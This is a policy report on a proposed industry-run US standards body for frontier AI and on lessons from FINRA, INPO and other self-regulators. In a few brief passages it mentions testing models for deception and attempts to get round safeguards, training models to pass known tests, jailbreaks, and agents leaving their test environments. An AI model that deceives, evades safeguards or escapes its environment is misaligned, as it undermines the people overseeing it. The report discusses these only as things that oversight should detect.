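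The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 contain almost nothing that can be checked. IT-Online (2026) reported that they grew out of confidential discussions after a September meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. Their themes include prudence at the frontier, human accountability, and a fair division of AI's benefits and burdens. Executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI attended the launch reception at Buckingham Palace, but the coverage did not list signatories, and attendance alone does not show that their companies signed.

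One of the principles is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as quoted by The National. After an accident, a developer and a deployer could both accept this principle and still disagree about who should pay. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers still had to put them into practice, which would mean being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

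## What is the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI?

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which was still a plan in early December 2026, would write common safety rules for the companies that build the most advanced models. The pledges described so far mostly let each company write its own rules. SAFA grew out of a more ambitious idea, in which the US government would have overseen it and eventually kept any model that failed its tests off the American market.

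### Hassabis's proposal

The idea comes from *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay that Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. Hassabis argued that commercial and geopolitical competition was advancing AI faster than anyone could understand it. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. AI companies would probably supply most of the money, since the tests need a lot of computing power and experts who could earn high salaries elsewhere.

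The body would first choose a set of benchmarks (standardised tests of ability) and a threshold on them. Any model above the threshold would count as "frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer let others download it. Weaker models, such as those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Developers would voluntarily submit frontier-class models up to 30 days before release. The body would then work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test whether each model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it showed signs of deception or tried to get round its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier-class model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

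AI companies would help write the first tests. But a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass them without making it safer. Hassabis therefore wanted the body to eventually develop its own secret tests, and to revise the whole set perhaps every three months.

Setting the threshold is harder than the essay suggests. Suppose the body sets it at 70 points in July and raises it to 80 in December because the leading models have improved. A model that scores 75 would need a review in July but not in December, although it would be just as useful to an attacker. If the body left the threshold at 70, it would eventually cover the start-ups that Hassabis wanted to exempt. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a company could apparently hand over its model two days before release and still comply with the voluntary stage.

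Press coverage described a more independent board than Hassabis's essay did. In the essay, he wrote only that the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), which drew on an interview with him, reports that a majority of members would be independent. A board with two outside experts, two open-source representatives and seven company executives would fit the essay but lack that majority.

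### Who endorsed it?

Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of rival companies. Within a day he had support from Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Musk was the most guarded, calling the framework "a good starting point for discussions". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that the government should regulate frontier models but preferred a federal agency with its own legal power to block them.

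None of the endorsements that TechCentral quoted commits a company to submitting a model or paying a share of the costs. But the executives had a good reason to want what Hassabis was proposing. In June, the government had frozen Anthropic's newest models with no established procedure for releasing them. Axios reported that OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, then agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, and released it publicly after negotiations and tests with the Commerce Department. After an experience like that, a company may well prefer a fixed 30-day review, even a compulsory one.

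### Why the government plan stalled

The White House had already struggled to agree on something weaker. In May it prepared an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days with the most powerful models before their release. Trump cancelled the order on the day he was due to sign it. The draft stated that it created no compulsory licence, but David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly worried that a voluntary review could later become mandatory. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that the Washington Post also attributed the reversal to calls from Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Musk and Meta denied it.

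In early June Trump signed a softer order with a voluntary 30-day review (Ehsan, 2026, *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order*). A month later the government was negotiating voluntary release standards with the companies, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). In the first stage of his plan, Hassabis therefore asked companies for little beyond what the government was already seeking. His main additions were a permanent body and a route from voluntary tests to compulsory ones. Sacks had reportedly feared that voluntary tests would lead to compulsory ones.

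The administration still took up the idea. Over the summer it circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation covering companies with state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, which cited two people who had seen a draft. This order was separate from the one Trump had cancelled in May. In mid-August officials presented the plan to Trump and to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Progress had reportedly stopped by 28 August, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026).

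Trump telephoned Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August. A senior White House official said that Zuckerberg opposed the new body. Another person briefed on the call said that Zuckerberg had asked Trump only to appoint people who shared the president's preference for light regulation, and had not asked him to drop the plan. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog* gives both versions. Several outlets described the call, but all relied on one Politico report, so their articles don't corroborate each other.

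In an August essay, Zuckerberg claimed that delaying a model by even a month would endanger America's lead over China. A 30-day review need not delay a release by 30 days, because the company can finish its own checks and prepare its servers during the review. But if the reviewers find a serious fault, the delay could be much longer, and a compulsory US test would not slow a Chinese developer that sold its models elsewhere. His argument therefore has some force against the compulsory stage, but very little against the voluntary one.

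Sacks had suggested a looser, voluntary alternative modelled on the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade body, which rates films. Musk supported it, according to Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, although he had praised Hassabis's framework weeks earlier. The industry would have run either scheme. Constantin (2026) concluded in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that the White House was now arguing over how much self-regulation to have, rather than whether to have any.

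Accounts differ on what stopped the draft. 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both could be true, since public opposition could have strengthened opponents inside the White House. The evidence about Huang is weaker. The Straits Times quotes him calling predictions of human extinction from AI irresponsible, but he said this on 14 September, more than two weeks after the draft stalled, and he was not talking about a standards body.

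### What the three companies are planning

The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on industry standards before the government became more involved, according to 李. The companies also had little prospect of a law, because Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November elections. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a self-regulatory body and that the idea came from Hassabis. Nine days later The Information reported the body's tentative name and said the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

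Only part of this is on the record. OpenAI confirmed the collaboration and its origin. The name, the timetable and the planned functions come from unnamed people, and Stan noted that her own outlet had not verified them. With that caution, SAFA would do four things:

- **Support testing before release.** It would set standards for tests by third parties, so that two testers who examined the same model would look for the same dangers.
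- **Standardise incident reports.** It would specify how developers report safety and security incidents. Who would receive the reports is unclear, and a report that went only to rival companies would be of little use to the public.
- **Qualify auditors.** It would decide which firms and individuals are competent to audit a frontier developer.
- **Spell out earlier pledges.** It would say what companies must do to fulfil the voluntary commitments they have already made.

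The fourth function may be the most useful. The researchers who scored companies on the 2023 White House commitments had to invent their own indicators. SAFA could write such indicators in advance, with the companies' agreement, so that a company could no longer choose a convenient meaning for a promise and then claim to have kept it.

Having SAFA qualify auditors carries more risk. At present a company can choose a lenient auditor, and a common qualification would make that harder. But if the companies control SAFA, they will also control who may audit them, and an auditor who embarrassed a member could have trouble renewing its qualification. The board could guard against this by letting people who don't work for a member decide which auditors qualify.

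### Unsettled questions

The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but members of the working group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complicated tests. Some wanted tests in addition to CAISI's. 李 reports that it was still undecided how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work, and that they might duplicate each other's efforts.

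A fairly natural division would be for CAISI to keep the tests that need classified knowledge, such as those on nuclear weapons, and for SAFA to take on those that mainly need engineers and computing power. But developers would then have to trust both bodies with unreleased models, and a company that disliked one body's result might appeal to the other.

The choice also determines how much money SAFA needs. A body that only writes standards could run on a budget like that of the Frontier Model Forum, which took in about $3 million in its second year. Hassabis wanted "substantial" funding because the body he proposed would run large-scale tests. Accounts of the SAFA plan don't include a budget or a formula for dividing the cost among the companies.

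Membership was unsettled too. SAFA would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need assessment, but its planners did not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Those developers could come under the standards later if their models reached the threshold. The gap is awkward because testing before release matters more for open-weight models. Once thousands of people have copied a model, its developer cannot switch it off as it could a model running on its own servers. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models might have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities that no government could control.

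Open-weight developers have their own reasons to be wary of SAFA. Some people in the industry feared that it would become a barrier to entry because established companies would write the rules that newcomers must meet. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objected to his larger competitors writing the rules, but not to common rules as such, and Cohere later backed the Paris call, which includes common technical standards. Giving a few seats to smaller and open-weight developers, as Hassabis suggested, would answer much of this complaint.

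The largest gap in the plan is sanctions. According to Stan, nobody has set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have. It could expel members, refuse to certify them or publish their failures, but there is no evidence that the companies have agreed to any of these.

The working group had also discussed who might run the body. 李's list includes Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not approached some of these people, and it is unclear whether all of them were still being considered. The list suggests that the companies wanted people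 both parties would respect, but it does not show that anyone has agreed to serve.

### What was lost with the government's role

| Feature | Hassabis's proposal (July) | Reported plan for SAFA (September) | Lost with the government's role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the body | Federal government | None | Yes |
| Submission of models | Voluntary, later compulsory | No compulsion reported | The compulsory stage |
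| Result of failing a test | Eventually, no US deployment | No penalty reported | Yes |
| Who tests | The body, with federal agencies and National Laboratories | Third parties; SAFA's own role undecided | The planned role for government laboratories |
| Models covered | All above a threshold, from any country | Those above a threshold, but probably not Meta's or many open-weight models at first | Power over unwilling developers |
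| Board | Independent experts and open-source representatives among the members | No composition reported | Unclear |
| Funding | Mostly from industry | No details reported | Unclear |
| Auditors | Encourage outside auditors | Qualify outside auditors | No |
| Incident reports | Not covered, beyond joint work on serious flaws after release | Common reporting rules | No, this is new |
| Earlier pledges | Not covered | Explain how to fulfil them | No, this is new |
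| Slowdown | The body could coordinate one | Not reported | Unclear |

SAFA looks much like the first, voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, with some useful paperwork added. It leaves out the second, compulsory stage, which weakens the first. If developers expect compulsory tests in a year, they have a good reason to join the voluntary ones now, because they can learn how the tests work and argue for changes. Without that expectation, they can stay out, or they can join, fail a test and release the model anyway.

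The comparison with FINRA has therefore become rather misleading, because FINRA answers to a federal agency and SAFA would not. Mint also points out that FINRA rarely vets particular investments before they go on sale, so even Hassabis's original plan resembled FINRA more in legal form than in daily work. A voluntary body that the industry runs by itself is closer to the film-ratings scheme that Sacks proposed.

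Leaving the government out has some benefit. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies need independent standards and audits, not a regulator under White House control. A president who could withhold approval from a model could also use that power to punish a company he disliked, and some critics of Hassabis's plan worried that it would leave this power with Washington. A body that three companies run would avoid political pressure, but it would not be independent in Gadinis's sense either, because it would still face commercial pressure.

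The government could also adopt SAFA's standards later, since the White House asked the companies to agree among themselves before it got further involved. That would restore Hassabis's second stage, though more slowly. It would also give the three companies great influence over rules that their competitors must follow, so the membership and voting rules they choose now could matter long after the voluntary period ends.

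### Has it launched?

SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. The news aggregator Archyde claimed in early October that it had formally started work with common testing protocols, but no company or major news organisation seems to have confirmed this. The companies had aimed to launch it at the end of 2026 or in early 2027.

Hassabis had hoped for a working body before the end of 2026. In August he stepped down from running Google's AI efforts and became chair of DeepMind to spend more time on policy, The National reported. He can now give the idea more attention, though he presumably has less authority to commit Google to it. In December he was promoting the Dumfries House Principles, and the remarks The National quotes do not mention SAFA.

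Other groups have started work on related standards. Of SAFA's planners, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Paris call's promise about common standards, but Google did not. The six signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They include Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives reportedly helped to stop the draft order. When officials and the signatories met on 3 December to set deadlines for the Accord, the White House statement, as Reuters reported it, did not mention SAFA.

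Because of those deadlines, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably have chosen their external auditors before SAFA has qualified any. SAFA will then have to accept those auditors, examine them afterwards or ask its own founders to replace them.

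## How do self-regulators in finance and nuclear power secure compliance?

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), on which Demis Hassabis modelled his proposal for AI, can put a brokerage firm out of business. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot close a nuclear plant, but an owner that didn't belong to it would have great trouble getting insurance. Both are private bodies that firms pay for and help to run. Each also works alongside a government agency with stronger powers, but the plan for SAFA includes no such agency.

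### How FINRA got its powers

In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let securities dealers form an association, register it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and discipline one another. William O. Douglas, who then chaired the SEC, wanted the industry to take the lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". Dealers registered an association the next year. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange and became FINRA.

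Membership was voluntary at first, but the association could forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so a dealer who stayed out had to trade at the same prices as the public. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public. A firm that FINRA expels can no longer do that business, and it cannot switch to a more lenient association.

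FINRA must submit its proposed rules to the SEC, which invites public comment and then approves or rejects them. FINRA's board, unlike the Frontier Model Forum's, has more governors from outside the industry than from inside it. Member firms elect seven governors, three of them from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large ones.

FINRA takes in more than $1 billion a year, mostly from fees on firms' revenue, trading and staff. Fines bring in much less, which is good because a regulator that depended on fines would have a reason to impose too many. FINRA accounts for fines separately. According to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, it invested $27.7 million that year in better tools for examinations, investigations and disciplinary cases.

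### From examination to expulsion

A case against a firm can go through six stages.

1. FINRA examines every member at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. A complaint from an investor can also start a case.
2. If examiners find a possible violation, investigators can demand records and testimony. A broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry.
3. Most firms settle. SG Americas Securities, for example, accepted a censure and a $90,000 fine in November 2025 without admitting or denying the findings, FINRA (2026) reported.
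4. If the firm contests the charges, a panel hears the case. It usually consists of a hearing officer whom FINRA employs and two people from the industry.
5. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.
6. An expulsion takes effect only when the SEC has reviewed it or the firm has let the deadline for review pass.

FINRA's *Key Statistics* shows how often cases end in each penalty. Disgorgement means giving up profits from wrongdoing, and restitution means repaying customers.

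| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Fines and disgorgement ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 |
| Restitution ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Individuals barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |

FINRA expelled only 19 of its more than 3,000 member firms in those five years, but it barred 1,102 individuals. Barring a person punishes whoever broke the rules and lets the firm's other employees and customers carry on. None of the joint AI bodies has a similar power over executives or engineers.

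The best figures for 2025 come from the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which uses a narrower count. It found that FINRA's disciplinary actions fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, while fines, restitution and disgorgement together rose from $87 million to $154 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). This rise does not show that FINRA became stricter, because fines alone would have fallen by 15 per cent without a single $26 million penalty against the broker Robinhood, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*.

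### Who gets their money back?

FINRA is better at punishing brokers than at compensating their customers. From 2020 to 2024 it ordered about $402 million in fines and disgorgement but only $130 million in restitution. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* reports that restitution fell again in 2025, by 35 per cent on a law firm's count. Some offences have no identifiable victim, so the two totals need not match. Customers who win claims through FINRA's arbitration service face a more serious problem, because a small firm may close before it pays. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, calculated that brokers had failed to pay about a third of the awards investors won in 2013.

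Critics also suspect that FINRA is too close to the firms that fund it. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor. Its examiners visited his firm repeatedly without discovering the fraud. But the SEC also missed the fraud, despite detailed tips, so a government regulator would not necessarily have done better.

Executives at small firms, by contrast, have complained privately for years that FINRA targets their firms because they lack the resources or clout to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026). FINRA could be both too lenient with large firms and too strict with small ones, but the yearly totals cannot show whether it is, because they do not separate firms by size.

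### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, has spent years arguing that FINRA's powers are unconstitutional. In March 2022 FINRA fined Alpine $2.3 million and ordered it expelled for allegedly charging customers unreasonable fees. Alpine's most successful argument has relied on the "private nondelegation" doctrine, under which Congress may give a private body a role in regulation only if a government agency supervises that body.

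The federal appeals court in Washington partly agreed on 22 November 2024. It held that FINRA could not use a fast-track procedure to expel Alpine before the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out, as Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains. Otherwise FINRA could have put the firm out of business before the SEC, which supervises FINRA, had considered the case. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) notes that the judges split 2–1 on FINRA's broader authority and did not decide whether its officers must be government appointees. The Supreme Court refused to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025, which left FINRA's structure intact, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025).

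The case then went back to a lower court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it on 23 April 2026 in what appears to be the latest ruling. According to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026), Alpine had not properly pleaded most of its claims, and it would have to take its claim that it was entitled to a jury trial directly to an appeals court. Howell stressed that the SEC can rewrite any FINRA rule and review any penalty. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that Alpine planned to appeal and that FINRA has changed its rules so that it cannot expel a firm without SEC review.

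FINRA's opponents doubt that the SEC really supervises it. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes the case of Frank Black, whose penalties of just over $70,000 took ten years to go through FINRA and the SEC. The group campaigns against the powers of federal agencies, so its view is partisan, but it makes a fair point that a right of appeal is worth less if the answer takes four years. In July a federal appeals court refused to rehear a separate challenge to FINRA's in-house proceedings (Bantz, *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge*, 2026). In October a broker asked the Supreme Court to consider FINRA's power to impose fines (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026).

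The courts have so far tolerated FINRA largely because the SEC can overrule it. A compulsory AI standards body would probably need a government agency with similar power over it for legal reasons alone. SAFA could avoid this legal problem while it remains voluntary, because it would not exercise government power.

### How INPO inspects a plant

Nuclear operators founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. A presidential commission had just told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to stricter federal ones. INPO's board consists of utility executives, most of them chief executives, so the industry formally has more control over INPO than brokers have over FINRA.

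*Changing Business as Usual*, from the US Oil Spill Commission's inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, gives the fullest short account of the methods of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO then had about 400 employees, roughly 60 of them on long-term loan from utilities, and a budget of $99 million. Utilities paid according to how many reactors they owned, which works out at about $950,000 per reactor. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

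INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, watching how people worked and handled simulated emergencies. It then took a week or two to write and review its report. The visiting employees could spot excuses that might fool an outsider, and they took good ideas home with them.

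INPO gave each plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. At an annual conference, its president gathered the heads of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every plant's grade. About 40 per cent of plants had a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner, in front of everyone at the conference, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

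The meetings made chief executives pay attention to details they would otherwise leave to subordinates. Michael Morris, chairman of the utility American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units.

Good grades also lowered a plant's insurance premiums. Utilities insured their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a company they owned together. NEIL required each operator to belong to INPO or show how it would obtain equivalent oversight. No operator had ever left INPO, and the Oil Spill Commission expected that if one did, NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing its cover.

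The public never sees the grades. INPO shares lessons from one plant with the others but removes the plant's name. It meets the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), four times a year and tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. After a campaign group asked for safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them. Secrecy encourages plant staff to be frank with inspectors, but it also prevents people who live near a plant from finding out that it has a grade of 4.

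### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1989

Rees's history *Hostages of Each Other* describes the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. It is also the standard source on INPO's hardest early case, the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which Philadelphia Electric operated. The Oil Spill Commission, which draws on Rees, concluded that the case established INPO's "clout" in the industry. A January 1988 letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board complicates that conclusion. The letter survives because Austin (1988), writing for the company, forwarded it to the NRC.

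| Date | What INPO did | What the NRC did |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Found declining performance and told the chief executive | |
| January 1986 | Reported a grade of 5 to the company | |
| June 1986 | | Criticised the management and fined the company $200,000 |
| November 1986 | Reported a slightly better grade of 4 | Its chairman met the chief executive privately |
| 31 March 1987 | | Ordered the plant to shut down |
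| April 1987 | Formed a panel of five industry advisers at the company's request | |
| August and September 1987 | Warned the board's committee that the management had not really changed; found the plant back at 5 | Questioned the recovery plan and publicly rebuked the executives |
| January 1988 | Sent the board Pate's letter, which blamed the senior management | |
| April 1989 | | Allowed the plant to restart |

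In its first warning, INPO told the company about the underlying problem, which was that managers were unwilling to confront poor work and believed head office would overrule them if they did. But for 27 months INPO could not get the company to fix this. Peach Bottom kept running for more than a year after it received a grade of 5, which by 2010 triggered a shutdown, according to the Oil Spill Commission.

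The commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown order. Pate gave a different cause in his letter. In late 1986 the company had hired six engineers from General Electric and put them on the operators' shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers saw operators asleep or playing video games in the control room and told managers. When the managers did not stop it, the engineers reported it to the NRC. INPO had warned of poor supervision, but Pate admitted that conditions were worse than the company had let INPO know.

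The engineers had an advantage over visiting inspectors because they were there day and night. That supports the case for the permanent evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. It also shows that such evaluators need someone with authority to report to if the company ignores them, as the engineers had in the NRC.

After the shutdown, the company blamed the operators, replaced some of them and rearranged its departments. Pate replied that the same managers in new positions were unlikely to do better. He asked the company to show his letter to the plant's co-owners, NEIL and the NRC, so that everyone with a financial stake in the plant or legal power over it would know INPO's view. The NRC had reached a similar view of the management. In September 1987 its chairman, Lando Zech, gave the executives what a spokesman called his strongest tongue-lashing, according to the Los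 Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

Several senior executives lost their jobs, and by September 1988 the company had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 1988). INPO deserves some of the credit, because it pressed the board to look at management above the control room. The company included two of Pate's recommendations in its revised restart plan, according to a summary in the NRC's archive (2020). But INPO had been making much the same complaint since 1984. The difference in 1988 was that the company could not run the plant again until the NRC was satisfied, and every month without the plant's electricity cost it money.

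### Did INPO make plants safer?

US nuclear plants have improved a great deal since the 1980s. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, a typical reactor then produced about 63 per cent of its maximum output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 it produced about 91 per cent and typically had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. These figures come from INPO's own chief executive, but output and shutdowns are hard to fake.

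It is much harder to show that INPO caused the improvement, because every utility joined, leaving no similar American plants outside INPO for comparison. According to Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. A model can help, but it has to separate INPO's influence from everything else that changed after Three Mile Island.

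The NRC held plants to stricter standards after the accident, and in 2000 it introduced a new system of oversight based on measured performance and risk (Energy Innovation Reform Project, 2026). Operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulating electricity markets and bringing reactors under fewer owners was associated with a 10 per cent improvement in operating performance. INPO may well have contributed to these changes by spreading good methods quickly, but nobody has established how much.

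A plant that runs well can still be dangerous. In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel. The previous autumn, NRC inspectors had worried about corrosion and prepared an order to shut the plant, but senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. INPO's regular inspections had not prevented the damage either. Ellis, a former head of INPO, later described self-regulation in a presentation as "not perfect and not sufficient".

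### Conditions for success

FINRA and INPO use very different methods, but four conditions help to explain why firms obey them.

| Condition | FINRA | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator behind the scheme | The SEC approves rules and can overturn penalties | The NRC can fine an operator or shut its plant |
| A price for leaving | The firm can no longer deal with the public | The operator would probably lose its insurance |
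| Measurable performance | Accounts, trading records and complaints | Output, emergency shutdowns and radiation doses |
| Firms that suffer from one another's failures | Somewhat, because scandals frighten investors | Strongly, because one accident can halt the whole industry |

The fourth condition matters less for FINRA, since the law requires brokers to join whether or not they care about their rivals' mistakes. INPO cannot compel anyone, so it relies more on a common interest.

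#### A regulator

The US government can act against a frontier AI developer, as it did in June when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, but it has no general power to license models the way the NRC licenses nuclear plants. Companies can fear another such intervention without knowing which precautions would prevent one. If SAFA found a member's model dangerous and the member disagreed, no agency could reliably act on SAFA's warning.

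The regulator also has to stay strong after self-regulation begins to work. Camacho reported that in 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, praised INPO's inspections as far more intrusive than his own agency's and cited the industry's safety culture to justify plans that included fewer NRC inspections. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026) warns that several recent developments have challenged the NRC's independence. If the NRC weakens, utilities will have less to fear from ignoring INPO. A successful AI standards body could likewise give politicians an excuse to reduce government oversight.

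#### A price for leaving

No reported part of the SAFA plan would put companies at a disadvantage for leaving or staying out. Insurance is the obvious way to do so, but it would work less well than it does for INPO. Federal rules require nuclear operators to insure their plants, and the utilities jointly own the insurer. An AI company can release a model without comparable insurance, and the largest companies could pay for many accidents themselves.

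Governments and large customers could instead buy only from members, which would be closer to the trading discounts of 1938. That might persuade a company that sells to banks or government departments to join, but it would have little effect on a developer that gives its model away. If member companies refused to deal with outsiders, they would face problems under competition law.

The nuclear industry is now having the same trouble with newcomers. Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the nine, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit to INPO's framework, which developed around much larger reactors. Insurers may persuade these companies to join once they have plants to insure, but AI start-ups may never face similar pressure from insurers.

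#### Measurable performance

Inspectors can compare a nuclear plant with other plants and with its own past performance, because plants stay in one place, use a small number of known designs and run for decades. A frontier model may be obsolete within a year, so INPO's two-year inspection cycle would miss some models entirely. A disciplinary case as slow as Alpine's would last longer than several generations of models.

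INPO tracks unplanned shutdowns, which happen often enough to be a useful measure and are a sign of poor maintenance or training even when nobody is in danger. The AI industry has no agreed equivalent, and measuring a model's abilities does not show how carefully its developer behaves. SAFA could start with simple measures, such as how long a company takes to fix a serious jailbreak or to notice that an agent has left its test environment. Companies that reported honestly would look worse at first than those that hid their failures, so an outsider would have to check the figures.

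#### Common misfortune

A nuclear accident can harm operators thousands of miles away, as when the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan led Germany to close its nuclear plants. American operators are also financially liable for each other's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor's owner must contribute if the damage from an accident at any one reactor exceeds that reactor's insurance. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that the industry created INPO because Three Mile Island made owners realise they shared this liability. That is probably overstated, since an owner could then owe at most $5 million per reactor for each accident. The maximum is now more than $150 million, so the argument has more force today.

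So far, only some of the misfortunes of individual AI companies have affected the others, and the companies have no mutual insurance scheme. A disaster large enough to bring restrictions on every developer would unite them more.

Frontier AI companies also compete much harder than the utilities that founded INPO. In 1979 most of those utilities were regional monopolies, and state regulators generally let them recover reasonable costs from customers. A utility could lend its best engineers to a struggling plant in another state without losing customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Google would see plans that Google wants to keep secret, and Google might gain or lose billions depending on what the engineer remembered.

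Some of INPO's methods could work despite that difficulty. A joint AI body could employ its own inspectors, pay them as well as the companies do and bar them from working for a member for some time after they leave. Its president could still gather the chief executives once a year and read out every company's grade. This would cost far more than the roughly $3 million a year the Frontier Model Forum runs on, but not much by its members' standards. INPO's budget in 2010 was about 0.1 per cent of what OpenAI alone was seeking from investors in September 2026.

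## What happened where industries policed themselves without a regulator behind the scheme?

US chemical makers, oil companies, internet platforms and video-game publishers have all run safety schemes that, unlike FINRA and INPO, had no government agency to enforce their rules. Laws applied to all four industries, but no official could penalise a firm only for breaking the scheme's code. SAFA would start in much the same position. The video-game scheme clearly did best, at least on the one task that outsiders measured.

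### Responsible Care

The main US chemical trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices but set no targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but let each company decide how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member, but by 2000 it had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

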